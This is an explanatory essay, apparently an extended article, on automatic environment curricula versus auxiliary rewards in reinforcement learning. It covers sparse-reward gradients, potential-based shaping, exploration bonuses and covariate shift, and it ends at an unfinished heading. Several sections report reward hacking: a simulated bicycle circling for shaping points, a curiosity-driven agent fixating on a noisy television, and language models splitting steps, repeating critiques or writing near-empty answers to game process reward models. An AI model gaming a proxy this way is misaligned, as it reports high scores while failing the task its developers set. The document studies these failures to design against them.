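# Automatic environment curricula as an alternative to auxiliary rewards

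## What can be done when an agent almost never finds a reward?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In an automatic environment curriculum, an algorithm chooses or builds the agent's practice tasks and changes them as the agent improves. Writers on curricula call the agent the student and whatever picks its tasks the teacher. The idea goes back at least to 1985, when Selfridge and colleagues trained a program to balance a pole on a moving cart, first with long, light poles and later with shorter, heavier ones. Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL*, trace the field to that experiment.

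When an agent rarely succeeds, a designer can add rewards for partial progress or for reaching unfamiliar situations, but agents sometimes collect these rewards without doing the task. A curriculum is an alternative that might avoid this problem, because it keeps the original reward and changes the environments the agent trains in.

### Why a student that never succeeds learns nothing

At each step, an agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward, which is often zero. One run from a start state to an end is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. The rule for picking actions is the policy, usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each action. The value function gives the average return that a policy collects from a given state onwards. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement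 Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) defines the goal of training as finding the policy with the highest expected return.

Many algorithms get there by following the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters raises the expected return fastest. They estimate it from a batch of episodes:

gradient estimate = average over episodes of (return − baseline) × (direction that makes that episode's actions more likely)

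The baseline is usually the average return. Subtracting it from an episode's return gives an estimate of the advantage, which measures how much better than usual the episode went. The update makes actions from episodes above the baseline more likely and actions from episodes below it less likely. If every episode in the batch returns zero, the average and all the advantages are zero, so the policy doesn't change.

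One example is a lock with 20 steps. At each step the student presses left or right, one of which is correct. A wrong press ends the episode. Twenty correct presses in a row open the lock and earn the only reward, which is 1. The combination never changes, and learning one step doesn't help with the next. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) treats a problem of this kind, the "combination lock", as a classical example, and Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, ran experiments on one called "blind cliff walk".

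An untrained student presses at random and opens the lock about once in 2^20 = 1,048,576 episodes. Its expected return is the product of its 20 probabilities of pressing correctly, q1 × q2 × … × q20. The derivative of this return with respect to q1 is the product of the other nineteen probabilities, which is initially 1/524,288. The true gradient is therefore tiny but not zero, and the student can only estimate it. With batches of 1,000 episodes, about one batch in a thousand contains a success, and the rest give an estimate of exactly zero.

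*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves a similar result for a chain of states with four actions in each. If the probability of the correct action is below one quarter in every state, the exact gradient shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain, even though the policy is far from optimal. A small gradient can therefore mean either that a policy is nearly optimal or that it almost never reaches the reward.

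Some video games give no reward until the player completes a long sequence of actions. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the first reward is a key. To reach it, the player must go down a ladder, down a rope, down another ladder, over a skull and up a third ladder. Salimans and Chen report that random play reached the key about once in half a million steps.

Language models meet the same problem when developers train them on maths questions with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A common algorithm for this, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of attempts at one question and compares each with the group's average:

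advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

When all attempts at a question fail, each reward equals the group's mean. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that the update depends on the spread of rewards within the group, not on how many attempts were wrong. According to *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), a question contributes a gradient of exactly zero when its attempts all fail or all succeed. GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model still applies, but it only pulls the model back toward that original. Between the extremes, *Actor-Curator* (2026) derives an average absolute advantage of 2√(p(1−p)) for a group with success rate p. This is 0 when p is 0, about 0.2 at one success in a hundred, and 1 when half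 the attempts succeed.

How much this harms training in practice is harder to measure. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of questions on which every attempt failed and the model's relative test score. But a weaker model fails more questions for many reasons, so the correlation is weak evidence of cause. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*. They kept only competition problems that a small Llama model failed in all of 128 attempts, and training directly on them brought marginal gains. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, call this problem the zero-reward barrier.

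The lock is hard only for learners of this type, which use only reward and so ignore the information in failed episodes. A systematic searcher would open it in at most 21 episodes. It tries left at each unknown step, and if the episode ends there, it records that the correct move is right, so every failure reveals one step. Exploration algorithms that keep track of what they have tried also solve the chain in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* in time that grows only polynomially with its length.

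### Adding a reward for each correct press

A designer can turn some of that information into an auxiliary reward, which is any term added to the task reward to guide learning. The task reward defines success, and here it is the 1 point for opening the lock.

If the designer adds 1 point for every correct press, half of all random episodes earn a point at the first step, and the expected return rises with q1 at a rate of 2, about a million times faster than before. Once the first press is reliable, the student regularly reaches the second and learns it, then moves on to the next. An idealized student that never changes a press once that press has earned a point fails about 20 times, on average, before it opens the lock. A novelty bonus, which rewards the student for reaching steps it has seldom reached, could have a similar effect without the designer needing to know the combination.

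The drawback is that the student now maximizes a different total, in which 20 of the 21 available points come from the added term. The count of correct presses is a proxy, a measurable quantity that training optimizes in place of what the designer wants. The proxy is harmless in this lock because the student can collect all 20 points only by reaching the end. But if a wrong press sent the student back to the first step and the episode ran until the lock opened, the student could collect points without limit by repeatedly making 19 correct presses and then a wrong one. Opening the lock would end the episode and stop the points. Scoring high on a proxy without achieving what it stands for is called proxy gaming, or reward hacking.

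### Starting one step from the end

With the original lock and its single reward, the student can start at the last step, with the first 19 presses already made. Random play then opens the lock half the time. Once the student has learned that press, it starts two steps from the end, where it has to guess only one press because it already knows the other. The starting point keeps moving back until the student starts from the beginning. The idealized student needs an average of two episodes per starting point, or about 40 in all, and it earns points only by opening the lock.

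Salimans and Chen measured how many steps a standard policy-gradient learner needed. The number grew with the square of the lock's length when they moved the starting point back gradually, and exponentially when every episode began at the first step.

Even a crude curriculum helps. With two starting points, ten steps from the end and then twenty, the agent needs an expected 1,024 + 1,024 = 2,048 episodes. *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that a curriculum beats direct training exactly when its stages together need less training than the final task does on its own. The saving is exponential when each of L stages needs roughly the L-th root of the amount of training needed for the direct approach. For the lock, the twentieth root of 1,048,576 is 2, so 20 stages of 2 episodes each take 40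 episodes. The paper's result for language models assumes a starting model that spreads its probability fairly evenly over the legal next steps. It also requires stages of comparable difficulty, since one very hard stage can cancel the whole saving.

A language model can start near the end of a problem if it is shown most of a solution. In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) reveal all but the last part of a worked answer and hide more of it as the model succeeds. If a solution has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, this turns a single search with success rate p^n into n searches with success rates near p. Their test task, much like the lock, was a chain of 16 linked parity checks that a random answer satisfies once in 65,536 tries. Ordinary reinforcement learning stayed at the 0.1 points available for correct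 formatting, but with partly revealed answers and the same reward function, the model learned the task in under 700 training iterations.

In theory, neither a curriculum nor auxiliary rewards has much advantage in speed. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, analysed a chain of H dependent steps. Training on the full chain with a reward only at the end requires batches that grow exponentially with H. With either a curriculum of growing length or a reward for each correct step, batches need to grow only in proportion to H. The proof for the curriculum assumes that the student does not forget earlier steps and that it masters each step before moving on. For the 20-step lock to open half the time, for example, each press must be right about 96.6 per cent of the time. The analysis also assumes a per-step reward that is never wrong, which favours auxiliary rewards because designers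 of real tasks rarely have a perfect detector of progress.

Curricula also require someone who can start the student in the middle of a task and who knows of a state near the end to start from. Salimans and Chen took their starting states from a recording of a successful game. They could reset the game to any of these states, but a robot and the kitchen it works in can't be reset so easily.

### Changing the return or changing the weights

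A level is one fully specified task, such as one maze, one maths problem, or the lock with a given number of presses to go. The task distribution is the set of probabilities with which levels come up in training. A curriculum is a task distribution that changes during training, and it is automatic if an algorithm makes the changes. The training objective is then an average over levels:

J(π) = Σ w(ℓ) × V(π, ℓ)

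Here π is the policy, w(ℓ) is the probability of level ℓ, and V(π, ℓ) is the expected return of π on that level. The two remedies alter different parts of this expression:

- an auxiliary reward changes the return: J(π) = Σ w(ℓ) × [V(π, ℓ) + A(π, ℓ)], where A is the expected sum of the added rewards;
- a curriculum changes the weights: J(π) = Σ w_t(ℓ) × V(π, ℓ), where w_t depends on the time t in training.

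Direct training on the lock uses only the level with 20 presses to go. The curriculum starts with one press to go, then moves to two, and so on up to 20.

The training weights serve only to improve performance on the target tasks. Portelas and colleagues define the aim of an automatic curriculum as the best possible performance on those tasks after a given amount of training, whatever the student practised on. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* similarly separates the start states used for training from those used to judge the policy. Its guarantees depend on whether the training starts cover the states that an optimal policy would visit. Training on the lock only from its first step fails that condition badly.

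### What a teacher can change

Start states are the simplest thing to vary. In 1996 Asada and colleagues taught a robot to shoot a ball into a goal by starting it close to the goal, then farther away. A teacher can also set goals, such as nearer or farther points for a robot arm to reach. It can set the parameters of an environment, such as the layout of a maze or the physics of a simulated robot hand. Or it can choose opponents, for instance by having a game-playing program train against earlier versions of itself. Portelas and colleagues list all of these methods. If a level consists of text or code, the teacher can write all of it. Sundaram and colleagues have one copy of a language model write maths problems and answers for another copy to practise on.

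Their survey also lists the reward function. Portelas and colleagues count curiosity bonuses as curricula because the bonus moves as the student explores, leading it through a sequence of places. Narvekar and colleagues likewise group changes to the reward with changes to start and end states, and note that the literature doesn't define "curriculum" consistently. The boundary between curricula and auxiliary rewards is partly a convention. A point for reaching step 5 of the lock is an auxiliary reward if the student receives it on the way to opening the lock. If reaching step 5 is a level of its own, which ends there and gives no other reward, the same point is a task reward and the level can be part of a curriculum. From here on, "curriculum" refers only to changes in which levels the student gets, and any term added to a level's task reward counts as an auxiliary reward, even if it changes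 as the student learns.

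## How do added rewards go wrong?

Auxiliary rewards come in two main kinds. The student gets shaping rewards for apparent progress, such as a correct press on the lock or a metre gained towards a goal. It gets exploration bonuses for reaching states that it has rarely visited or can't yet predict.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments the agent earned a reward whenever it moved closer to the goal and lost nothing when it moved farther off. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres radius around its starting point, according to a passage that Klassen (2016) quotes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

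Suppose the bicycle earned 1 point for every metre it moved closer to the goal and lost none for moving away. If it rode in a circle with a radius of 20 metres, far from the goal, it would get about 40 metres closer during one half of each lap and 40 metres farther away during the other. Each lap would earn about 40 points, even though the bicycle finished no nearer to the goal.

Klassen's slides reduce the problem to a row of four positions, with the goal beyond the last one. The student loses 1 point for each step between positions and earns 100 for the final step into the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each forward step between positions. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so going forward and back gains 1 point. Going straight from the first position to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106 points. A student that first goes forward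 and back ten times earns 116, and it can always earn more by delaying its arrival.

Discounting can hide the problem. Most algorithms multiply a reward that arrives t steps in the future by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, the direct ride is worth about 103 points and endless looping about 51, so the agent does better by riding to the goal. With γ = 0.999, the direct ride is worth about 106 and looping about 501. A shaping reward that is harmless in one training run can therefore ruin another that uses a higher discount factor.

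### Potential-based shaping

The profit disappears if a step back costs as much as a step forward earns. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) turned this into a general rule, which Klassen's slides present. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, as an estimate of how promising the state is. A move from s to s′ then adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the row of positions, with no discounting (γ = 1), the potentials could be 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal's potential could also be 9. A step forward still earns −1 + 3 = 2 points, but a step back now loses 1 + 3 = 4. Going forward and back loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added rewards.

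The proof consists of adding up the extra rewards over an episode that passes through states s_0, s_1, …, s_T:

Σ γ^t × [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

The potential of every state between the first and the last appears twice in the sum, with a plus sign when the student arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. The two terms have the same discount, so they cancel and leave only the terms for the first and last states. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s_0), whatever the student did. Each policy's expected return from s_0 therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best. The result also holds for episodes that never end if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, because γ^T Φ(s_T) then shrinks to zero as T grows.

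Without discounting, the shaping rewards around a loop sum to zero. With discounting, the shaping rewards around a loop of n steps that returns to s sum to (γ^n − 1)Φ(s), which may not be zero. But the loop also delays all later shaping rewards by n steps, and the resulting change in their discounted value cancels this sum.

Terminal states with different potentials can create a bad incentive. Suppose a crash also ends the episode, and the designer gives a crash near the goal a potential of 9 and a crash near the start a potential of 0. With no discounting, the student earns 9 points more for crashing near the goal than near the start. Setting the potential of every terminal state to zero removes this incentive. In Klassen's row, the goal can keep its potential of 9 because his undiscounted version assumes that every policy eventually ends there. Shaping adds 9 points to both rides, raising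 the direct ride from 97 points to 106 and a ride with one extra loop from 95 to 104.

Added rewards therefore don't always change which policy is best, but the guarantee that they won't depends on rewarding the agent for changes in potential rather than for being in a promising state. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly rewarding promising states can go wrong. Their example has a goal with a large reward, a stepping stone with a reward of −1 per visit, and a common state where the agent spends a long time after each visit to the goal. Suppose the goal's reward is 100 points, the wait lasts 1,000 steps and the designer mistakenly assigns 5 points to the stepping stone. An agent that stays on the stepping stone collects 5 points a step, while one that keeps returning to the goal averages about 0.1. Under the true reward, staying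 on the stepping stone yields −1 a step, the worst possible average. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a little value into the reward has this effect if the goal's reward is large enough and the wait is long enough.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the task reward, even if that reward is flawed, but whether the student finds this policy depends on Φ. Klassen notes that learning would be easy if Φ equalled the value function of the best policy, but if the designer already knew that function, there would be little left to learn. Ng and colleagues used estimates instead. In a grid where an attempted move succeeded 80 per cent of the time and otherwise went in a random direction, they set Φ to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

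For the lock, even a perfect count of correct presses wouldn't help the student described earlier, because it learns only from whole-episode returns. If Φ is the number of correct presses so far, and zero once the episode ends, a student that gets three presses right and the fourth wrong earns 3 points and then loses 3. Every failed episode still returns zero, so the gradient estimate from failed episodes is also zero. GRPO has the same problem when it compares the total rewards of several attempts at one question, because the shaping term adds the same constant to each total.

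Potential-based shaping can help algorithms that store an estimate of how good each action is and update it after every step. Wiewiora (2003) proved that such a learner makes the same updates with shaping as it would without shaping if Φ were added to its initial estimates. The added term acts as a starting guess that experience can correct, so it is safe but also weaker than a point for every correct press.

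*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) notes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics relied on simpler shaping rewards, without the guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. Such rewards can work well if the designer finds and removes loops that the agent could repeat to collect extra reward.

### Bonuses for novelty and surprise

The simplest exploration bonus counts visits. In a classic version, which *#Exploration* (2016) extends to large state spaces, the student receives

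bonus = β / √n(s, a)

where n(s, a) is the number of times it has taken action a in state s, and β sets the size of the bonus. The hundredth try earns a tenth as much as the first. Because the bonus fades, the task reward eventually dominates.

Counting works poorly with camera images, since almost every image is new. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, reward surprise instead. One network condenses each image into a list of features, and another predicts the next features from the current ones and the student's action. The bonus is the squared prediction error, scaled by a constant η:

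bonus = (η/2) × ‖predicted next features − actual next features‖²

As the student revisits a place, the predictions improve and the bonus falls. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea in a maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. Students with only the task reward never found the goal. With the bonus added, they typically learned to reach it every time.

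Prediction errors can also stay high because the environment is random. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) gives the examples of a coin flip and a television showing white noise. The student can watch the screen forever without learning to predict it, so the bonus never fades. If reaching the goal would end the episode, a bonus of 0.01 per step outweighs a goal reward of 1 when the student can watch for more than 100 steps. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) calls this "noisy TV" behaviour reward hacking, because prediction error is a proxy for what the student could learn.

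Pathak and colleagues tried to avoid the trap by training the feature network to infer which action the student had taken from the images before and after it. Leaves moving in the wind don't help identify the action, so training doesn't push the network to represent them. Burda and colleagues then put a television in their maze and gave the student an action that changed the channel at random. The picture now depended on the student's own actions, and this slowed learning drastically, although some students eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

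Bhaskara and Wang (2026) measured this more cleanly in *Curiosity-Critic*, using a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in the left half showed a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the right half showed a new random pattern at every visit. There was no task reward. The student started in the right half, at the border, and its score was its prediction error on the left half after 35,000 steps.

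| What the student followed | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| prediction-error bonus | 7.11 |
| visit-count bonus | 5.59 |
| random wandering | 2.35 |
| prediction error minus estimated noise | 1.86 |

Guessing one half for every pixel would give an error of 7.07, so the student with the prediction-error bonus had learned almost nothing about the left half. It had moved entirely into the noise within the first few thousand steps. The best method subtracts a running estimate of the error that training cannot remove. Random wandering does unusually well here because the grid is small and has no obstacles. In Burda and colleagues' maze, by contrast, a student without a bonus never reached the goal.

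### Language models and partial credit

Developers of language models often add rewards for the quality of intermediate steps. These rewards usually come from a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of a solution. This is like rewarding each correct press on the lock, except that the scores can be wrong and the model being trained determines what counts as a step.

*ScalePRM* (2025) describes students gaming such scores in opposite ways. In one design, the average score of the steps made up 40 per cent of the reward. Students split simple operations into many tiny steps, which raised the share of correct ones. A solution with three correct steps and one wrong one gets 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30 from this term. Splitting the three correct steps into 19 raises this to 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38, although the mistake remains. Another design divided the reward by the number of steps, and students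 put their whole solution into a single step, which scored a perfect 1 out of 1.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a case closer to the bicycle. A model that writes critiques and judges answers earned an outcome reward, plus a process reward when its critiques resembled human ones. The process reward first measured how many of the human points the model covered, so the model wrote far too many critiques and did worse on benchmarks. The developers switched to a measure that also penalizes superfluous points, but late in training the model began to repeat identical critiques. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell, and the developers had to tell the scoring model to check for repetition.

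*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that models frequently repeat early steps that earn partial credit, and subtracts 0.3 points when a solution loops without reaching the right answer. Another remedy is to use the minimum of the step scores instead of their sum, so that extra good steps earn nothing. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), summing the scores is a primary cause of gaming, and using the minimum substantially reduces it.

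But a minimum can also be exploited. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on competition problems with a process reward model as the only reward. The trained models scored above 0.9 out of 1 while solving fewer than 4 per cent of the problems, and about 43 per cent of the gain in reward came from style. One of the process reward models used the minimum over steps, and models trained on it wrote very little, since a solution with almost no content contains few errors. These results probably overstate the danger of an added reward, because a reward for correct answers would have discouraged this behaviour.

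### Can the designer remove the bonus in time?

Defenders of auxiliary rewards reply that the added term only has to last until the student finds the task reward. Visit-count bonuses fade by themselves, and a designer can reduce other terms on a schedule or remove them before training ends. For example, a coding model might earn credit for each passed test only during a warm-up. The last phase of training then optimizes only the task reward.

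Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, go further by never giving the student the bonus. They train a separate copy of a language model, the explorer, with a novelty bonus for correct answers only. When wrong answers also earned the bonus, the explorer could raise its reward by writing novel nonsense. The student first learns to imitate up to 500 of the explorer's correct solutions and then trains on correctness alone. In the four-round version, the weight of the explorer's bonus falls from 0.75 to 0.25. On maths benchmarks, a single round beat standard training that ran for four times as many steps.

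Their comparison also gives a reason not to rely only on removing the bonus later. Adding it directly to the student's reward, with a weight of 0.5, made the student's answers more varied, but its maths scores fell slightly and its general abilities fell below those of the original model. A reward for correct maths answers doesn't measure those general abilities, so a final phase without the bonus may not restore them.

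Shaping can also fail if the added reward stops too early. If the bicycle is still circling when the shaping reward stops, it has never reached the goal, so the task reward gives it nothing to learn from. Two years after the bicycle experiments, Randløv (2000), in *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem*, changed the environment instead of the reward.

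## Does changing the tasks leave the goal unchanged?

A curriculum changes only the weights in the training objective. The strongest argument for curricula is that this reweighting can't change which policies are best. It rests on three premises:

- one policy is best on every level at once;
- every level keeps some weight, however small;
- the rules and the task reward of each level stay the same.

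### Why reweighting preserves the best policies

Let V*(ℓ) be the highest return that any policy gets on level ℓ, and let π* be a policy that gets it on every level. For any weights w and any policy π,

J_w(π*) − J_w(π) = Σ w(ℓ) × [V*(ℓ) − V(π, ℓ)]

The term in brackets is the regret of π on level ℓ, the best return achievable there minus the return π gets. Regret is never negative, so π* is a best policy under every set of weights. If π does equally well, the sum is zero, and because every weight is positive, π must have zero regret on every level. So for any positive weights, the best policies are exactly those with zero regret on every level.

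Such a policy exists if the student can observe everything relevant about its situation. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* cites a theorem by Bellman and Dreyfus (1959) that a single policy is best from all start states of such an environment. Each level of the lock is a start state and the student knows which step it is on, so one policy, the correct combination, is best on all 20 levels. The theorem also covers a set of different mazes if the student can see which maze it is in, because the maze can count as part of the state.

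An arbitrary added reward can change the best policy even on a single level, where a curriculum has nothing to reweight. In the row of four positions described earlier, 3 extra points for each forward step made going back and forth score higher than finishing. No mix of starting positions could do that, because without the extra points every step between positions loses 1 point. Potential-based shaping is the exception among added rewards, since it also preserves the best policies.

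The argument takes the task reward as given. If that reward is flawed, a curriculum preserves the flaw.

### Two doors that look alike

Suppose a student must choose between a left and a right door. Level A makes up 90 per cent of real cases and gives a reward of 1 for going left. Level B makes up the other 10 per cent and gives a reward of 3 for going right. The wrong door gives no reward, and the student can't tell the levels apart.

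| How often B occurs | Average for going left | Average for going right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (real world) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 50% (curriculum) | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Left is best in the real world, but right becomes best once B makes up more than a quarter of training, as it does under a curriculum that serves the two levels equally often. The proof fails here because no policy has zero regret on both levels. Potential-based shaping would not cause this problem, because on each level it adds the same constant to every policy's return, so left would remain best in the real world.

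A teacher that selects tasks with high regret can make the problem worse. When the student goes left, its regret is 3 on B and 0 on A, so the teacher presents B. Once the student has switched to the right door, its regret is 1 on A and 0 on B, so the teacher presents A. The student can then switch back to the left door, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely.

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift. In statistics, covariate shift means that the inputs in training have a different distribution from those in use. The shift is harmless if what the student has observed so far identifies the level, and if every level that occurs in the real world also occurs in training. Curricula of visible goals are therefore safe from it. The shift can be harmful when the student can't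 discover a fact before it has to act, or can do so only with great difficulty, as with black ice that a driver can't see in advance.

A student that observes its full current state can still face a partially observed problem. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar, 2021) shows that this happens when the student trains on a limited number of levels, because it is then uncertain about how unseen levels work.

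### Correcting for the real frequencies

*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) describes the classical correction for covariate shift, which weights each example by its real frequency divided by its training frequency. In the 50:50 curriculum, episodes on A count 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times and episodes on B count 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times, so going left is again worth 0.9 and going right 0.3. But this correction can cancel the curriculum. If the only real task is the lock with all 20 presses to go, the easier levels have a real frequency of zero, so the student would learn nothing from them.

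Another option, which Jiang and colleagues call naive grounding, is to let the teacher control only what the student can see. They tested it in a game where the student crosses up to eight rooms, kicking down locked doors on the way, and then eats either an apple or a banana. The apple is correct 70 per cent of the time and the banana 30 per cent, and the reward for a correct choice is 3 for the apple and 10 for the banana. The student can't see which is correct, so it should always choose the banana, which gives an average reward of 3.0, compared with 2.1 for the apple.

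The uncorrected teacher used a version of prioritized level replay, which stores levels and replays those where it estimates that the student's regret is high. The share of levels with apple as the correct answer swung widely during training, and after 200 million steps the student it trained performed worst of all. The student trained with domain randomization, which uses random levels with the real frequencies, levelled off at an average return of about 1.0. With naive grounding, the teacher could vary the number of rooms but had to keep the apple correct 70 per cent of the time. Its student learned to choose the banana and could cross more rooms.

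Naive grounding works well in this game because the hidden fact matters only at the last step, but black ice affects the whole drive. If the teacher has to keep ice as rare as it is in reality, the student gets little practice handling it.

Jiang and colleagues designed sample-matched prioritized level replay, or SAMPLR, for such cases. It lets the teacher serve as much ice as it likes but corrects what the student learns from each action:

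1. The teacher picks a level by its usual rule, such as an unusually icy track, and the student starts driving.
2. At each step, the algorithm combines the real frequency of ice with what the student has encountered so far. In the driving test, the starting estimate was one icy tile in 16. If 5 of the first 20 tiles were icy, the estimate for the remaining tiles would rise to (1 + 5)/(16 + 20), or one in six.
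3. The algorithm copies the exact physical state of the car into a second simulator and redraws the ice on the unvisited tiles from this estimate.
4. The student picks an action, and the second simulator computes the reward and the next state.
5. The student learns from this computed outcome, and the teacher uses it to score the level. The drive itself continues on the track that the teacher picked.

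In the two-door example, the second simulator would draw A 90 per cent of the time even if the teacher had chosen B. Going left would earn an average of 0.9 and going right 0.3, whatever the curriculum. On an icy track, the teacher's choice still matters because it determines which situations the student encounters, such as a skid at the entrance to a bend.

The proof that SAMPLR preserves the best policy resembles the argument for visible levels, with histories in place of levels. A history is everything the student has seen and done so far in the episode. The student can choose a separate action after each history, and SAMPLR evaluates that action using the real probabilities. Training on some histories more often therefore doesn't change the best action after any of them. The guarantee covers only histories that occur in training.

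Jiang and colleagues trained drivers for 5 million steps and tested them on Formula 1 tracks that were longer and more complex than the training tracks. Completing a track earned 1,000 points, minus a small penalty for each step. The table gives average returns over ten training runs.

| Ice on the test track | Domain randomization | Uncorrected curriculum | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
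| realistic, usually little | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% of tiles | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% of tiles | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% of tiles | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR did as well as naive grounding in realistic conditions and better when ice was common, although no method drove well with ice on 60 per cent of the tiles. The uncorrected curriculum did worst in every row because it trained drivers on less ice than domain randomization did. Returns are higher on clear tracks, and regret estimates tend to rise with returns, so the teacher chose those tracks more often. The problem was therefore not the excessive caution described in Jiang and colleagues' introductory example.

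These results show what the correction achieves under ideal conditions. The second simulator was a perfect copy of the first, and the algorithm could calculate the probability of ice exactly. Training took 42 hours instead of 24. In general, SAMPLR needs a simulator that it can reset to any state, or a good learned model of one. It also needs the real distribution of whatever is hidden. A designer may know that distribution from data or from the rules of a game of chance, or can estimate it from samples.

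A wrong estimate of how often each level occurs can make SAMPLR teach the wrong behaviour. If the designer believes B makes up 30 per cent of cases instead of 10, going right seems to be worth 0.9 and going left 0.7. SAMPLR would then teach the student to go right, which earns 0.3 in the real world, where going left would earn 0.9. When levels look alike, their frequencies are part of the goal, and designers can get them wrong just as they can get a reward wrong.

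### Limited capacity and forgetting

A student may see the difference between two levels but have too small a network to act on it. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* also analyses restricted classes of policies that may not contain the best one. If a network can learn only one action for both doors, labelling the doors A and B doesn't help, because the best policy it can represent still depends on how often each level comes up. A larger network would solve this problem, but it couldn't recover information that the student never receives.

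Even a large enough network can lose what it has learned, because training on one level changes parameters the network also uses on others. *Towards Eliminating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks* (2026) proves that a curriculum inevitably causes some forgetting if its tasks have different optimal parameters. The proof assumes smooth, strongly convex losses, which have a single minimum and are much simpler than those of neural networks.

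Experiments with language models show a similar effect. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, saved the successful solutions that models produced during reinforcement learning, then trained fresh copies of the models to imitate them in either their original order or a shuffled one. In all six combinations of model and subject, the copies trained in the original order forgot more. For a small Llama model learning to program, the final success rate on each problem was on average 12.4 percentage points below its earlier best with the original order, and 4.3 points below with shuffling. But the original order also produced higher peaks, and in two of the six cases a better final success rate.

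The original runs sampled problems uniformly from a fixed set, with no deliberate curriculum. But problems that the model always or never solves contribute no gradient, so the mix of problems it learns from changes as it improves. Forgetting can therefore occur with a fixed task distribution as well as with a curriculum.

A teacher can counter forgetting by returning to old levels. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) brought back problems that a model had once solved in every attempt. The model failed some attempts in 269 of 1,275 such reviews (about 21 per cent). Those failures give the model a gradient again, so it can relearn the problem. Devoting about 2 per cent of the training problems to review raised the average score on eight image-and-text benchmarks from 60.25 to 64.06. *AdaCuRL* (2025) also found that performance on easier problems could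 decline as a curriculum moved to harder ones, and that revisiting the easier problems helped.

### Levels that drop out of training

If a level's weight falls to zero, π* is still a best policy under the new weights, but so is any policy that does badly only on that level. If the two doors had visible labels and the teacher stopped presenting B, training would no longer distinguish a student that handles B correctly from one that always goes left.

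Dropping a level is harmless if other levels exercise the same skills. The curriculum for the lock ends with only the full 20-press level, but a student that opens the lock from the start still practises every later step. The coverage condition in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* is stricter. If training never starts in a state that the best policy visits, the paper's guarantee does not apply, although the student may still learn to handle that state by passing through it.

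If a few levels hide information the student needs, a teacher that selects for regret can stop serving all the others. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical, with the goal on the left in one and on the right in the other. The student gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for choosing the wrong side. Its best strategy is to guess, which gives an average return of 0 and a regret of 1 on each maze. The other levels are ordinary mazes, where the student could learn to get a return of 0.9, so its regret there is at most 0.9. A teacher that always serves the level with the highest regret ends up choosing each T-maze half the time and never serving the ordinary mazes, where the student could still improve.

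If a fixed share of training is reserved for the target distribution, every target level can still be sampled. This makes the curriculum less concentrated, and if the share is very small, the student may get too little practice on a rare level to learn it.

### When the teacher also writes the reward

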